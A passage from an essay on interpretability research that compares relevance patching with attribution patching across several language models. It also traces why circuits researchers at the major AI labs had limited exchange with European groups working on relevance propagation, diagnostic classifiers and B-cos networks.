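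| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 / 0.993 | 0.961 / 0.982 | 0.671 / 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 / 0.967 | 0.981 / 0.986 | 0.728 / 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
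| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 / 0.981 | 0.933 / 0.965 | 0.684 / 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |

The paper's abstract highlights the most extreme case in the table, the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. Relevance patching did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons, but the gains were often small for attention outputs. The one exception was the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small, where attribution patching was slightly better.

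Attribution patching failed partly for reasons Nanda had already identified. Normalisation makes it unreliable for the residual stream, and it is also unreliable for the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, which works almost like a second stage of the word embedding. Relevance patching did noticeably better in both places. Because correlation is sensitive to extreme values, a few badly estimated components could account for much of the difference in the MLP results.

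The results are weaker for large models. Relevance patching did worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, with correlations between 0.549 and 0.622. In GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2, each tested at more than one size, the correlations for the residual stream and the MLP outputs were lower in the largest model than in the smallest. Attribution patching did even worse on Qwen2-7B, so relevance patching is still the better low-compute estimate there, but it does not replace checking important components by actual patching.

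In these experiments, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues froze the normalisation denominators and the gates of the activation functions, and added the half rule for Qwen2 and Gemma2, but did not freeze the attention proportions. The gains therefore come from the less disputed rules and are not evidence for either side of the argument about the softmax. They are consistent with the 2022 results, where freezing the denominators produced most of the improvement.

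#### Subject-verb agreement again

A further experiment returned to subject-verb agreement, using sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have", not "has". The researchers searched Pythia-70M for circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. They compared relevance patching with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the two activations and is usually more accurate than a single gradient.

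They used 300 examples to find the circuits and 100 others to test them. Both methods produced about equally faithful circuits, though integrated gradients needed ten steps for each estimate. Roughly 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half of it. This seemed to confirm the view that neurons are poor building blocks for circuits.

### Circuits made of neurons

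Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), of Stanford and the research organisation Transluce, studied the same agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B and came to a different conclusion in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They independently developed the same attribution method at the same time as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, and adopted the name RelP for simplicity. This is good evidence that the idea follows naturally from trying to repair gradients in transformers, though it doesn't make either group's experiments more reliable.

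Arora and colleagues defined neurons as an MLP layer's activations before the layer shrinks its vector back to the original size, whereas earlier comparisons had used the output after that step. The non-linear function acts on each of these activations separately, which encourages individual activations to become meaningful during training. This change made the circuits about 100 times smaller. It probably also explains part of the contrast with the 1,500 neurons in the much smaller Pythia model.

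They selected the neurons with the highest scores on 300 pairs of sentences, then tested the circuits on 40 new pairs for each kind of sentence. To measure faithfulness, they set everything outside the circuit to its average value. Completeness measured how much of the performance remained when the circuit itself took its average values, so the ideal results are 1 and 0. Let $m(M)$ be the full model's score difference between the right and wrong verb forms, $m(C)$ the difference with only the circuit $C$ intact, $m(\bar{C})$ the difference with only the rest intact, and $m(\emptyset)$ the difference with every unit at its average:

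$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

With relevance patching, about 200 neurons came close to the ideal on both measures. Integrated gradients needed more neurons and ten backward passes instead of one. Relevance patching also did slightly better for autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, but not for those trained on the residual stream. Arora and colleagues report that it was also the best attribution method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

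Faithfulness scores can favour the wrong circuit, as Geng and colleagues showed for several search methods. The completeness test reduces that concern here, since removing a circuit that merely performs well under the replacements would not necessarily destroy the behaviour. The sentences are a greater limitation because they follow four simple templates, so the same neurons can serve the same function in each one. When Li and Subramani studied a wider range of tasks, they found much less overlap between the neurons that were important for different examples of a task.

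The study also measured connections between neurons. Starting with the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed roughly 100,000 connections to recover more than 80% of the model's performance. They admit that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

#### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic used transcoders to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Arora and colleagues repeated this with the neurons of a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They found 257 neurons with high scores for the answer "Austin" and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions were especially meaningful. These formed six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

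The researchers then strengthened, weakened or reversed each group. Every intervention except the one on the "state" group changed the model's top answer, five of the six in all. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of a set of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

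A different model and different units gave the same groups as Anthropic's graph, which is striking. But the researchers already knew which groups to look for when they chose the 23 neurons, and they chose the strength of each intervention from a range of values. The interventions are better evidence that these neurons affect the answer than that the six groups describe the whole computation.

The result weakens the case for transcoders as a necessary first step. Neurons belong to the original model, so a graph built from them needs no error terms for faulty reconstruction and no compute-intensive training. Transcoders might still be better where single neurons have many meanings. Arora and colleagues point out that Anthropic never reported the most direct comparison, which would apply the same gradient-based tracing to neurons instead of transcoder features.

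### Pruning by relevance

Relevance scores can also guide pruning, the removal of parts from a model. Researchers at Fraunhofer HHI, including several who developed AttnLRP, did this in *Attribution-Guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025). Rezaei Jafari and colleagues credit the work with showing that relevance-guided pruning supports both compression and circuit discovery.

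The same ranking can be used to shrink a model, by removing the components that matter least across many kinds of text, or to find a candidate circuit for one task, by removing those that matter least for that task. For targeted correction, a developer would instead remove components that matter for an unwanted behaviour but matter little for anything else. This condition is hard to meet, because Li and Subramani found that circuits of heads and MLP blocks largely overlap across tasks.

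### Untested models and tasks

The largest model in either study of relevance patching is Gemma 2 9B, which Arora and colleagues used for additional experiments. Neither study covers models at the scale of today's leading systems, and accuracy declined from Qwen2-0.5B to Qwen2-7B, so it may not hold at that scale. Anthropic has applied frozen attention and normalisation to a commercial model, but it replaced the MLP layers with transcoders, so its results don't test the relevance rules for neurons.

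The tasks are also narrow. Most experiments measure the choice of a single next token, and the comparison with real patching uses matched pairs of prompts. Arora and colleagues also found compact agreement circuits without such pairs, by measuring each activation against zero. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues name free-form writing and tasks with no obvious contrasting prompt as next steps.

It is also unclear whether relevance patching should freeze attention. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left it unfrozen and Arora and colleagues froze it, but they used different models and tests. Comparing both versions on the same models, and checking them against real patching, would help settle the choice for circuit discovery, though it might not settle the argument over heatmaps.

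## How far the research groups cite and use each other's work

Relevance patching combines a Berlin method with one proposed by Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper. Anthropic's attribution graphs freeze the same quantities as the 2022 relevance rules, but the two groups seem to have arrived at this step independently. The distance between the European institutes and the hub labs therefore depends on whether one counts citations, shared methods or joint papers. Joint papers are the best evidence of contact, because a paper can cite a method as background without using it. Researchers can also use a method without citing a particular group that developed it, especially if several groups did so at about the same time.

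### Published citation analyses

Published citation analyses of interpretability research do not separate the Berlin, Amsterdam and Saarbrücken groups from the hub labs. The most detailed one, *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), covers research on language. Its graph of 185,384 papers contains every paper from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language processing, plus the papers that these cite and the papers that cite them. A classifier assigned the added papers to conference tracks such as "machine translation" or "interpretability and analysis". On two sets of papers with known labels, it was right about interpretability 78.1% and 87.8% of the time.

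Mosbach and colleagues found that interpretability is well connected to the rest of language research. Most citations to interpretability papers came from other tracks. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from the same year. They also measured how often a paper lies on the shortest path between two others in the citation graph. Interpretability had the second-highest median of any track on this measure, behind large language models.

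Mosbach and colleagues tried to distinguish passing citations from real influence, using labels from the database Semantic Scholar. The 50 most cited papers from outside interpretability often cited interpretability work, but in 28 of them the database classed none of those citations as highly influential. The same approach could show whether circuits researchers draw on relevance propagation or just mention it. Mosbach and colleagues did not attempt this because they treated interpretability as a single track, so their graph does not distinguish an Amsterdam probing paper that cites Anthropic from one that cites another probing paper.

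The choice of conferences is another problem for this question. The starting set leaves out the main machine-learning conferences, Anthropic's website and the forum LessWrong, where circuits researchers publish much of their work. It also leaves out BlackboxNLP, the interpretability workshop where Giulianelli and colleagues presented their agreement study. Work from these places enters the graph only through a link to an ACL or EMNLP paper. Relevance propagation and B-cos networks both began in image research, which the starting set doesn't cover.

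A survey of 138 language researchers and practitioners partly makes up for this, since respondents could name any paper that had influenced them. Probing appeared in 24% of the 29 papers named more than once. Mosbach and colleagues also mention the "residual stream", from Anthropic's 2021 framework paper, as an influential metaphor. Language researchers evidently knew both probing and the early transformer-circuits work by 2024, though we can't infer from this how well the researchers behind them knew each other's papers.

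*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) compares academic disciplines rather than research groups. In explainability research, computer scientists cite psychologists more often than psychologists cite them, but they cite medical researchers less often than medical researchers cite them. All four programmes belong to computer science, so this comparison doesn't distinguish between them.

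*What holds AI safety together?* examines the hub labs through co-authorship. It covers 200 hand-collected AI safety papers, starting with landmark papers and adding others from social media, forums and searches for prominent researchers. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced more papers than any other institutions but ranked much lower as collaborators. The paper interprets this as a sign that they are more insular than universities and non-profits. The network as a whole was not strongly divided by type of institution, with an assortativity of 0.087. A value of 0 would mean that type makes no difference, and 1 that all links join institutions of the same type. Such insularity would make joint papers with the European institutes less likely, but it would affect American universities too.

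#### Counting a field by its name

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 1,963 publications from 2024 related to "explainable artificial intelligence" in Web of Science. A search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned 23 from the same year. The gap mostly reflects which name researchers use for their work and where they publish it.

The knowledge graph in *Mechanist* (2026), built to support AI-assisted research, contains about 13,000 papers and research blogs on mechanistic interpretability, including some blogs that ordinary academic databases don't index. The total covers many years and uses a broader definition, so it isn't directly comparable with the 23, but it suggests that a citation count based on Web of Science would miss a large part of what circuits researchers have written. Keyword searches can also miss related work because, as *Mechanist* points out, researchers often describe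 closely related mechanisms in different terms.

### References in a small sample of papers

Ameisen and colleagues discuss earlier ways of finding circuits at some length, including activation patching, attribution patching, learned masks and the analysis of information flow. They do not name relevance propagation there, and they mention probing once, as part of a long line of research on models like BERT. Their references may still include the Berlin papers, since a paper can cite work without naming it in the text. But the omission does show that they didn't think they needed to compare their method with relevance propagation.

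In their acknowledgements, which suggest whom they were in contact with, they thank 35 people, several of them from Google DeepMind, for reading an early version. The list includes Belinkov, who wrote the history of probing classifiers, but nobody who wrote the founding papers on relevance propagation, diagnostic classifiers or B-cos networks.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) set an agenda for the field. Its 29 authors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT, Tel Aviv University and other places, but none listed an affiliation with the institutes in Berlin, Amsterdam or Saarbrücken that developed the three methods. The author list does not show whether the paper cites those institutes' work.

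The survey by Barez and colleagues covers a longer period of the field's history, but it cites the 2015 relevance propagation paper only in a sentence about how debates over attention resemble earlier ones about saliency maps and feature attribution. Its short history of probing lists seven studies from 2015 to 2018, none of them from Amsterdam. Barez and colleagues do know the Amsterdam work, since they credit the 2018 intervention by Giulianelli and colleagues elsewhere in the survey. One of the survey's authors, Yanai Elazar, led the study that introduced amnesic probing.

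Newer papers on circuit discovery treat relevance propagation as a standard method. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes three methods that take less computation than testing every connection by intervention: attribution patching, a version of it that uses integrated gradients, and relevance patching. Michael Hanna, an Amsterdam researcher, led the work on the integrated-gradients version, and relevance patching came partly from TU Berlin. The paper criticizes all three methods for still needing forward and backward passes at every step of the search.

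The table covers these papers and several others that have already come up.

| Work | Link to the other side | Type of link |
|---|---|---|
| **Circuits research** | | |
| Ameisen and colleagues, 2025 | One mention of probing; relevance propagation not named among related methods | Background |
| Sharkey and colleagues, 2025 | No author from the three European institutes | No joint authorship |
| Li and Subramani, 2026 | A method based on relevance propagation, used to check results from a gradient-based one | Tool |
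| Arora and colleagues, 2026 | The same method as relevance patching, developed independently under what became a shared name | Tool |
| *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, 2026 | Relevance patching and Hanna's version of attribution patching | Background |
| Barez and colleagues, 2026 | The 2015 relevance paper and the 2018 Amsterdam intervention | Background |
| **Research from the European institutes** | | |
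| Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2025 (Berlin) | Circuit discovery as one purpose of pruning | Shared aim |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, 2025 (Berlin, with others) | Attribution patching and circuits of sparse autoencoder features | Tool and joint authorship |
| Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, 2025 (Saarbrücken) | Sparse autoencoders inside B-cos networks | Tool |

This sample is small and deliberately chosen. It includes prominent circuits papers and papers picked because they connect the two sides, so the table can show that links exist but not how common they are.

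Within those limits, the two halves of the table differ. All three European papers take up a method or aim from circuits research. The circuits papers that use relevance propagation date from 2026, and the earlier ones at most mention European work. However, the European papers are also recent, and Berlin papers from 2016 would contain no circuits methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe document public complaints by language researchers about circuits papers that ignored earlier work, but the table can't show how common this was.

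### Relevance propagation

Researchers in Berlin and at Google worked together well before relevance patching. Pieter-Jan Kindermans worked at TU Berlin and then joined Google Brain, which later became part of Google DeepMind. Two papers from this period had authors from both places.

*Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2018) begins with a problem that affects even a linear model. Suppose the first input contains a signal plus some interference, and the second input contains only the interference. If the signal is 3 and the interference is 2, the inputs are 5 and 2. A model can recover the signal exactly with weights of 1 and −1:

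$$1 \times 5 + (-1) \times 2 = 3$$

The 0-rule of relevance propagation gives the inputs scores of 5 and −2. These add up to the correct total of 3, but the second input gets a large score even though it contains none of the signal and the model uses it only to cancel the interference. The paper's remedy, PatternAttribution, estimates from the data how each input varies with the signal and adjusts the weights in the backward pass accordingly. In the example, it assigns the entire 3 to the first input.

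*The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) was more critical. The researchers added a constant to every input and adjusted the network's first layer so that its outputs stayed the same, but some explanations changed. For example, if a model simply returns its input, gradient times input gives an input of 2 a score of 2. If the input is raised by 10 and the model subtracts 10 again, the output is still 2, but the score rises to 12.

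Two co-authors of this second paper, Julius Adebayo and Been Kim, later developed the randomisation tests for saliency maps. Some of Google Brain's criticism therefore came from people who had worked directly with Berlin researchers and knew their methods well. Sara Hooker, another co-author, also co-wrote the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues. These personal links spread doubts about attribution to the wider field, but they did not make relevance propagation a standard tool for finding circuits.

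That began to change in 2025 with the work of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues. Of the projects in the sample, theirs most clearly combines a European method and a circuits method and includes a hub-lab researcher.

Arora and colleagues discovered the same procedure independently, so their work is only weak evidence that circuits researchers learned it from researchers in Berlin. Li and Subramani used a relevance-based method as a second check. This more ordinary use may be a better sign of acceptance, because they didn't set out to promote the method.

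Anthropic's own graphs have the greatest overlap in computation with the Berlin group's work but the least visible contact with it. Whether Anthropic ranks among the groups closest to Berlin or among the most distant therefore depends on whether one counts shared equations or named methods.

### Diagnostic classifiers and Amsterdam researchers

Probing is by far the most widely used of the three methods at the hub labs, though it may not count as a European method. The labs use probes mainly as detectors, whereas the Amsterdam researchers used them to test hypotheses about a network's algorithm. The labs' monitors are therefore evidence that probing in general has spread, but little evidence of whether anyone there has read the arithmetic experiments.

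Barez and colleagues credit the 2018 Amsterdam intervention only as a precedent. In the sample, one person connects Amsterdam to the hub labs more strongly than this citation does.

#### Michael Hanna and circuit-tracer

Hanna, of the University of Amsterdam, helped to build circuit-tracer, an open-source library for making attribution graphs. The original method was hard for outsiders to use because Anthropic had developed it on its own models, and researchers had to train transcoders before applying it to any others. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the library on 29 May, two months after the first paper on attribution graphs. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the project, together with Decode Research. The library produces graphs for popular open-weight models, and users can also explore them on the website Neuronpedia without writing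 code.

Hanna was then a core contributor to a larger project, published on Neuronpedia, in which researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs. Hanna also worked on the public viewer for circuits in OpenAI's weight-sparse model. An Amsterdam researcher has thus contributed to circuit-analysis tools from two of the three largest hub labs.

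Other researchers now build on this collaboration. *Circuit Insights* (2025) lists circuit-tracer among its references, next to Anthropic's work on superposition and Google DeepMind's public collection of sparse autoencoders. But the collaboration drew on an Amsterdam researcher's skill rather than on the diagnostic classifier, and circuit-tracer computes transcoder graphs by Anthropic's method. Counting only citations of Hupkes and colleagues would therefore miss the connection, while counting only affiliations might wrongly suggest that Anthropic had adopted Amsterdam's older methods.

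#### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition is another, looser link between Amsterdam and circuits research. It splits each activation in a network into the part that comes from a chosen word or phrase and the part that comes from everything else. It then tracks both parts forward through the layers, whereas relevance propagation works backward from the output.

Splitting is easy in a weighted sum and harder in a non-linear function. If $\beta$ is the chosen phrase's part, $\gamma$ is the rest and $f$ is a function with $f(0) = 0$, one solution is to average the phrase's effect when it comes first and when it comes last:

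$$\beta' = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[f(\beta) + \big(f(\beta + \gamma) - f(\gamma)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose "keys" contributes 3 to a ReLU unit and the other words contribute −1, so the unit outputs 2. "Keys" accounts for 3 if it is added before the other words, and for 2 if it is added after them, because it then raises the output from 0 to 2. Averaging over both orders gives 2.5 for "keys" and −0.5 for the other words, which add up to the output.

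Murdoch, Liu and Yu, at Berkeley and Google Brain, introduced contextual decomposition for LSTMs in *Beyond Word Importance* (2018). In Amsterdam, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes generalised it in *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019), so that researchers could choose which interactions between a phrase and the rest of the sentence to count as the phrase's own. They applied it to agreement and pronouns and found that the model relied heavily on default answers, which it gave unless something in the sentence indicated otherwise. A plain probe would have had trouble finding this, because a default doesn't have to come from any particular word.

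Hsu and colleagues later adapted contextual decomposition to transformers in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024). They traced the contributions of attention heads instead of words, and tested the method on standard circuits such as the one for the names task. Yu co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced contextual decomposition, so the method reached circuits research mainly through Berkeley rather than Amsterdam. The Amsterdam paper is an important separate development of the method, and sharing a method makes it easier for the two sides to understand each other's results, but this is weaker evidence of exchange than Hanna's work.

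### B-cos networks

In their work on B-cos networks, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues adopted sparse autoencoders from mechanistic interpretability, but none of the circuits papers in the sample uses a B-cos network or has an author from the Saarbrücken group.

The survey by Barez and colleagues has a section on models designed to be interpretable, but no subsection on B-cos networks. The subsections there cover feature-sparse, weight-sparse and attention-sparse training, a change to the basic units of computation known as MOLT, and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn the functions on their connections. B-cos networks would fit in this section because they also change the basic units of computation. The survey might still mention them in passing.

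Nobody in the sample has combined the B-cos design with OpenAI's weight-sparse training either. Some links between European groups are also weak. Böhle and colleagues did not include relevance propagation among the methods they tested in 2022, although it was then seven years old and came from another German institute.

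## Why exchange was limited

Saphra and Wiegreffe give the fullest account of why mechanistic interpretability developed separately from older research. Chris Olah coined the name to distinguish work on circuits from saliency maps, then the dominant way of explaining image classifiers. Circuits were new by comparison. But when circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, others had already been studying the internals of neural networks for language since at least 2016, using probes, studies of single neurons and interventions. The newcomers had much the same aims as this existing community but did not engage with it, which Saphra and Wiegreffe call a historical accident.

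Both researchers come from that older community, and their history is mainly about its relations with the newcomers. They cite the Amsterdam work repeatedly, but they mention the 2015 relevance propagation paper only in a list of saliency methods and do not discuss B-cos networks, so their explanation may not hold for Berlin or Saarbrücken.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses of "mechanistic interpretability", two technical and two cultural. Applied to three pieces of European work, they give different answers:

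| Sense | What it covers | Berlin heatmap of an input | Amsterdam probe | Amsterdam intervention of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | No | No | Yes |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Research from the mechanistic interpretability community | No | No | No |
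| Broad cultural | Any research on AI interpretability | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 2018 intervention by Giulianelli and colleagues meets the narrow technical definition of mechanistic interpretability but not the narrow cultural one. For the cultural definition, Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to a community by how the lead authors entered the field, regardless of the method used.

Nanda had the same difficulty in his 2022 guide to the field. He avoided a strict definition and wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct", partly because of its culture and research taste. He credited activation patching to the ROME paper, which used it to locate and edit facts in a language model. He counted the technique as mechanistic but not the paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two other groups had already applied activation patching to neural networks in 2020.

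Some researchers want a stricter technical definition, under which an explanation must trace a complete causal path from input to output. This would also exclude most early circuits research, including the work on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat what followed it.

### Complaints about ignored work

By 2023 circuits researchers were submitting more of their work to academic conferences, and language researchers began to complain in public. Belinkov welcomed a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on reading and controlling a model's internal representations, but wrote that it ignored much work from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was the time of year when "we reinvent probing again". Michael Saxon complained about people who study language models without seriously engaging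 with papers from the main language-processing conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected these posts as illustrations, so the posts are better evidence that some researchers were annoyed than of how often circuits papers left out earlier work.

Stephen Casper, also of MIT, made a more detailed complaint from inside AI safety. *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023) argued that the safety community had renamed or reinvented several existing lines of research. His main example is superposition. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had described "entangled" representations in 2012, and many papers on disentangling them followed. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had used both "polysemous" and "superposition" in 2016 for word vectors with several meanings. Casper thinks the new vocabulary kept two groups from noticing that they were working on the same problem. He accepts that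 Olah and colleagues knew the entanglement literature, and that a 2022 paper from Anthropic discussed it much more thoroughly.

Some readers disagreed. One argued that reinventing and reframing ideas is valuable in itself. Another thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word for one of Casper's other examples, the similarity between explaining a circuit and synthesising a computer program. That criticism is fair, since two problems can be similar without either group of researchers having copied or overlooked the other's results. Superposition is a better example because the concepts, and even some of the words, were the same.

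### Different questions and different models

Circuits researchers can reply that researchers used earlier methods to answer other questions. Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability into three threads: building models that are interpretable by design, explaining why a model made a particular decision, and explaining how a model solves a general class of problems. B-cos networks belong to the first thread, relevance propagation to the second, and mechanistic interpretability to the third. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as producing insights mainly for researchers and developers rather than for end users or the public. The Berlin group instead had a classifier's expert users in mind.

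Some European philosophers agree with the labs on this point. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that XAI has followed a divide-and-conquer strategy, which cannot show how a system works as a whole. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, lists relevance propagation among the techniques that help researchers break a network into functional parts, but does not regard saliency methods alone as complete mechanistic explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a definition meant to separate mechanistic interpretability from other approaches. It requires explanations to be about the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, describe causal mechanisms and be falsifiable. An ordinary heatmap would fail at least the causal requirement.

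Different research questions do not seem to be the main reason exchange was limited. The Amsterdam research on the algorithms that networks learn was the closest to circuits research, yet the circuits papers examined earlier rarely mention it. Different questions better explain the limited exchange with the Berlin group, at least until 2025. That year, Anthropic's researchers used attribution graphs to study a question close to the Berlin group's, but the two groups still had little visible contact.

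Another possible cause is that the groups studied different kinds of model. Relevance propagation and B-cos networks began with image classifiers, while the hub labs moved to language. This difference can't explain the limited exchange with Amsterdam, where researchers had studied language from the start, or with Berlin in 2020, when OpenAI's circuits researchers were also working on image classifiers.

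This explanation does fit the B-cos work in Saarbrücken. The first B-cos paper appeared in 2022, after the circuits researchers had turned to language, and the version for language models followed only in 2025. Explainability research as a whole was slower to turn to language. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 46% had applications in computer vision and 26% in language. The researchers checked 25 of the model's classifications by hand and agreed with 88%, so the percentages are approximate, but errors of that size could not easily explain the gap.

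### Distrust of saliency maps

Olah explained in two posts in 2024 why he chose the name "mechanistic interpretability". He recalled that around 2018 many of his colleagues at Google Brain were deeply sceptical of saliency maps, and that shortly before he left, a senior colleague told him "all interpretability is bullshit". He wanted a name that would persuade such people to take a second look. He was writing about six years later, but he was describing his own motives, and his account is consistent with criticism that researchers published at the time, including the randomisation tests from Google Brain.

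Distrust of saliency maps explains well why the hub labs had little exchange with Berlin, since relevance propagation was best known for its heatmaps. It does not explain the limited exchange with Amsterdam, because the same objection does not apply to probes. It may partly explain the limited exchange with Saarbrücken, since B-cos explanations of images also look like saliency maps, though I know of no researcher at the hub labs who rejected them for that reason.

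Some of the Google Brain critics had written papers with Berlin researchers, so their distrust of Berlin's methods did not come from ignorance. Circuits researchers had evidently turned against heatmaps but were still willing to use backward passes. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2022, uses gradients much as a saliency method does, and Saphra and Wiegreffe describe it as the return of gradient-based attribution to the mechanistic toolbox. Even so, almost three years passed before Rezaei Jafari and colleagues combined attribution patching with relevance propagation. Relevance propagation's reputation as a way to make heatmaps may have contributed to the delay, as may the lack of good rules for transformers before 2022.

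### Forums, workshops and peer review

Until mid-2023, circuits researchers published most of their work on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, discussed it on Discord and Slack, and met at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI safety argued against publishing at all, because a better understanding of neural networks might also help developers build more dangerous ones. Others wanted more contact with academics. Bereska and Gavves wrote in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) that the most accessible introductions to the field were still scattered across blogs and lists.

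These habits also led academics to neglect mechanistic research. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, researchers who studied the interpretability of language models were at first mostly unaware of it. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that circuits researchers may have taken the academics' absence from the forums as a lack of interest, when many of the academics did not know that the forums existed.

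Academic rules also discouraged contact. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main language-processing conferences, used to restrict authors from posting preprints around the time of submission and review. This rule, since dropped, was a serious obstacle for people used to sharing results immediately. Conference papers also took extra work. In 2023 Nanda said that he had put considerable effort into rewriting one of his studies to suit academic interests and language, though he hoped doing so would bring the field more attention.

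Differences in venue better explain why academics overlooked circuits research than why circuits researchers overlooked academic work. The founding papers on relevance propagation and diagnostic classifiers appeared in *PLOS ONE* and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, which are both free to read, so circuits researchers in San Francisco had access to them.

Reading habits are a more plausible reason. Casper had often heard people in AI safety advise junior researchers to start projects instead of spending much time on the literature. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their reading on language models with work from 2021 or 2022. A newcomer who followed such a guide would have missed the Amsterdam experiments, the first criticisms of probing and most of the work on relevance propagation. Such reading habits would affect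 all three European groups, but they should matter most for Amsterdam, whose main papers were the most relevant and among the oldest.

### Motives and money

Many circuits researchers entered the field because they feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says it is overridingly important to understand what AI models are thinking and how they operate. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that arguments about existential risk drew in people from outside natural language processing, and sometimes from outside machine learning, who had no particular reason to know the earlier literature.

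The European groups had more varied aims, from understanding how networks handle language to checking image classifiers for spurious cues. Regulation, often named as another motive for XAI, seems to matter less in practice. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and only 8.8% gave compliance as a goal of their explanations, while 58.8% wanted to increase trust and 52.9% wanted to debug models. The legal motive also appears at the labs, since Amodei mentions decisions that the law requires someone to explain.

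Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that AI safety was the common goal of the mechanistic and language-processing communities. This goes further than Saphra and Wiegreffe, whom they cite. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute social responsibility and curiosity to both communities, but associate concern about catastrophic risk with many of the mechanistic researchers in particular.

Funding also came from different sources. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, gave millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability. According to the Wikipedia article *Mechanistic interpretability*, the funder Open Philanthropy included a section by Olah on interpretability in its 2021 call for proposals. Sharkey and colleagues wrote their research agenda on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic organisation.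 In Berlin, by contrast, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues acknowledge support from Germany's federal research ministry for BIFOLD, the institute where two of them work.

The same acknowledgements contain an exception. Farnoush Rezaei Jafari also received support from MATS, a programme that brings newcomers into AI safety research, and completed the project's foundational experiments there. The paper therefore had both public and philanthropic funding. Researchers with different funders and motives can still use each other's methods, as the labs' use of probes for monitoring shows. These differences probably affect exchange more indirectly, since grants and training programmes help determine whom a new researcher meets and which papers a mentor recommends.

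Saphra and Wiegreffe say that language researchers increasingly use the newcomers' term "mechanistic" for their own work, partly because funders and students are looking for such work. This makes the two communities look closer than they may be, since a researcher can adopt the label without changing methods or reading different papers.

### Cost and access

Compute requirements alone do not explain which methods the hub labs adopted. Relevance propagation needs little compute, but it had little influence on circuits research for years. The explanation does fit probes, which need little compute and were adopted, and it seems to fit B-cos networks, which need more and were not.

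Relevance propagation takes some expertise, however. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that users have to choose suitable rules for each architecture, while a plain gradient works on any model. Such convenience matters to many users. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 52.9% said they chose explanation methods because they were easy to implement or well documented, and 47.1% because they were popular. Only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research. The survey was not aimed at circuits researchers, but they probably care about convenience too.

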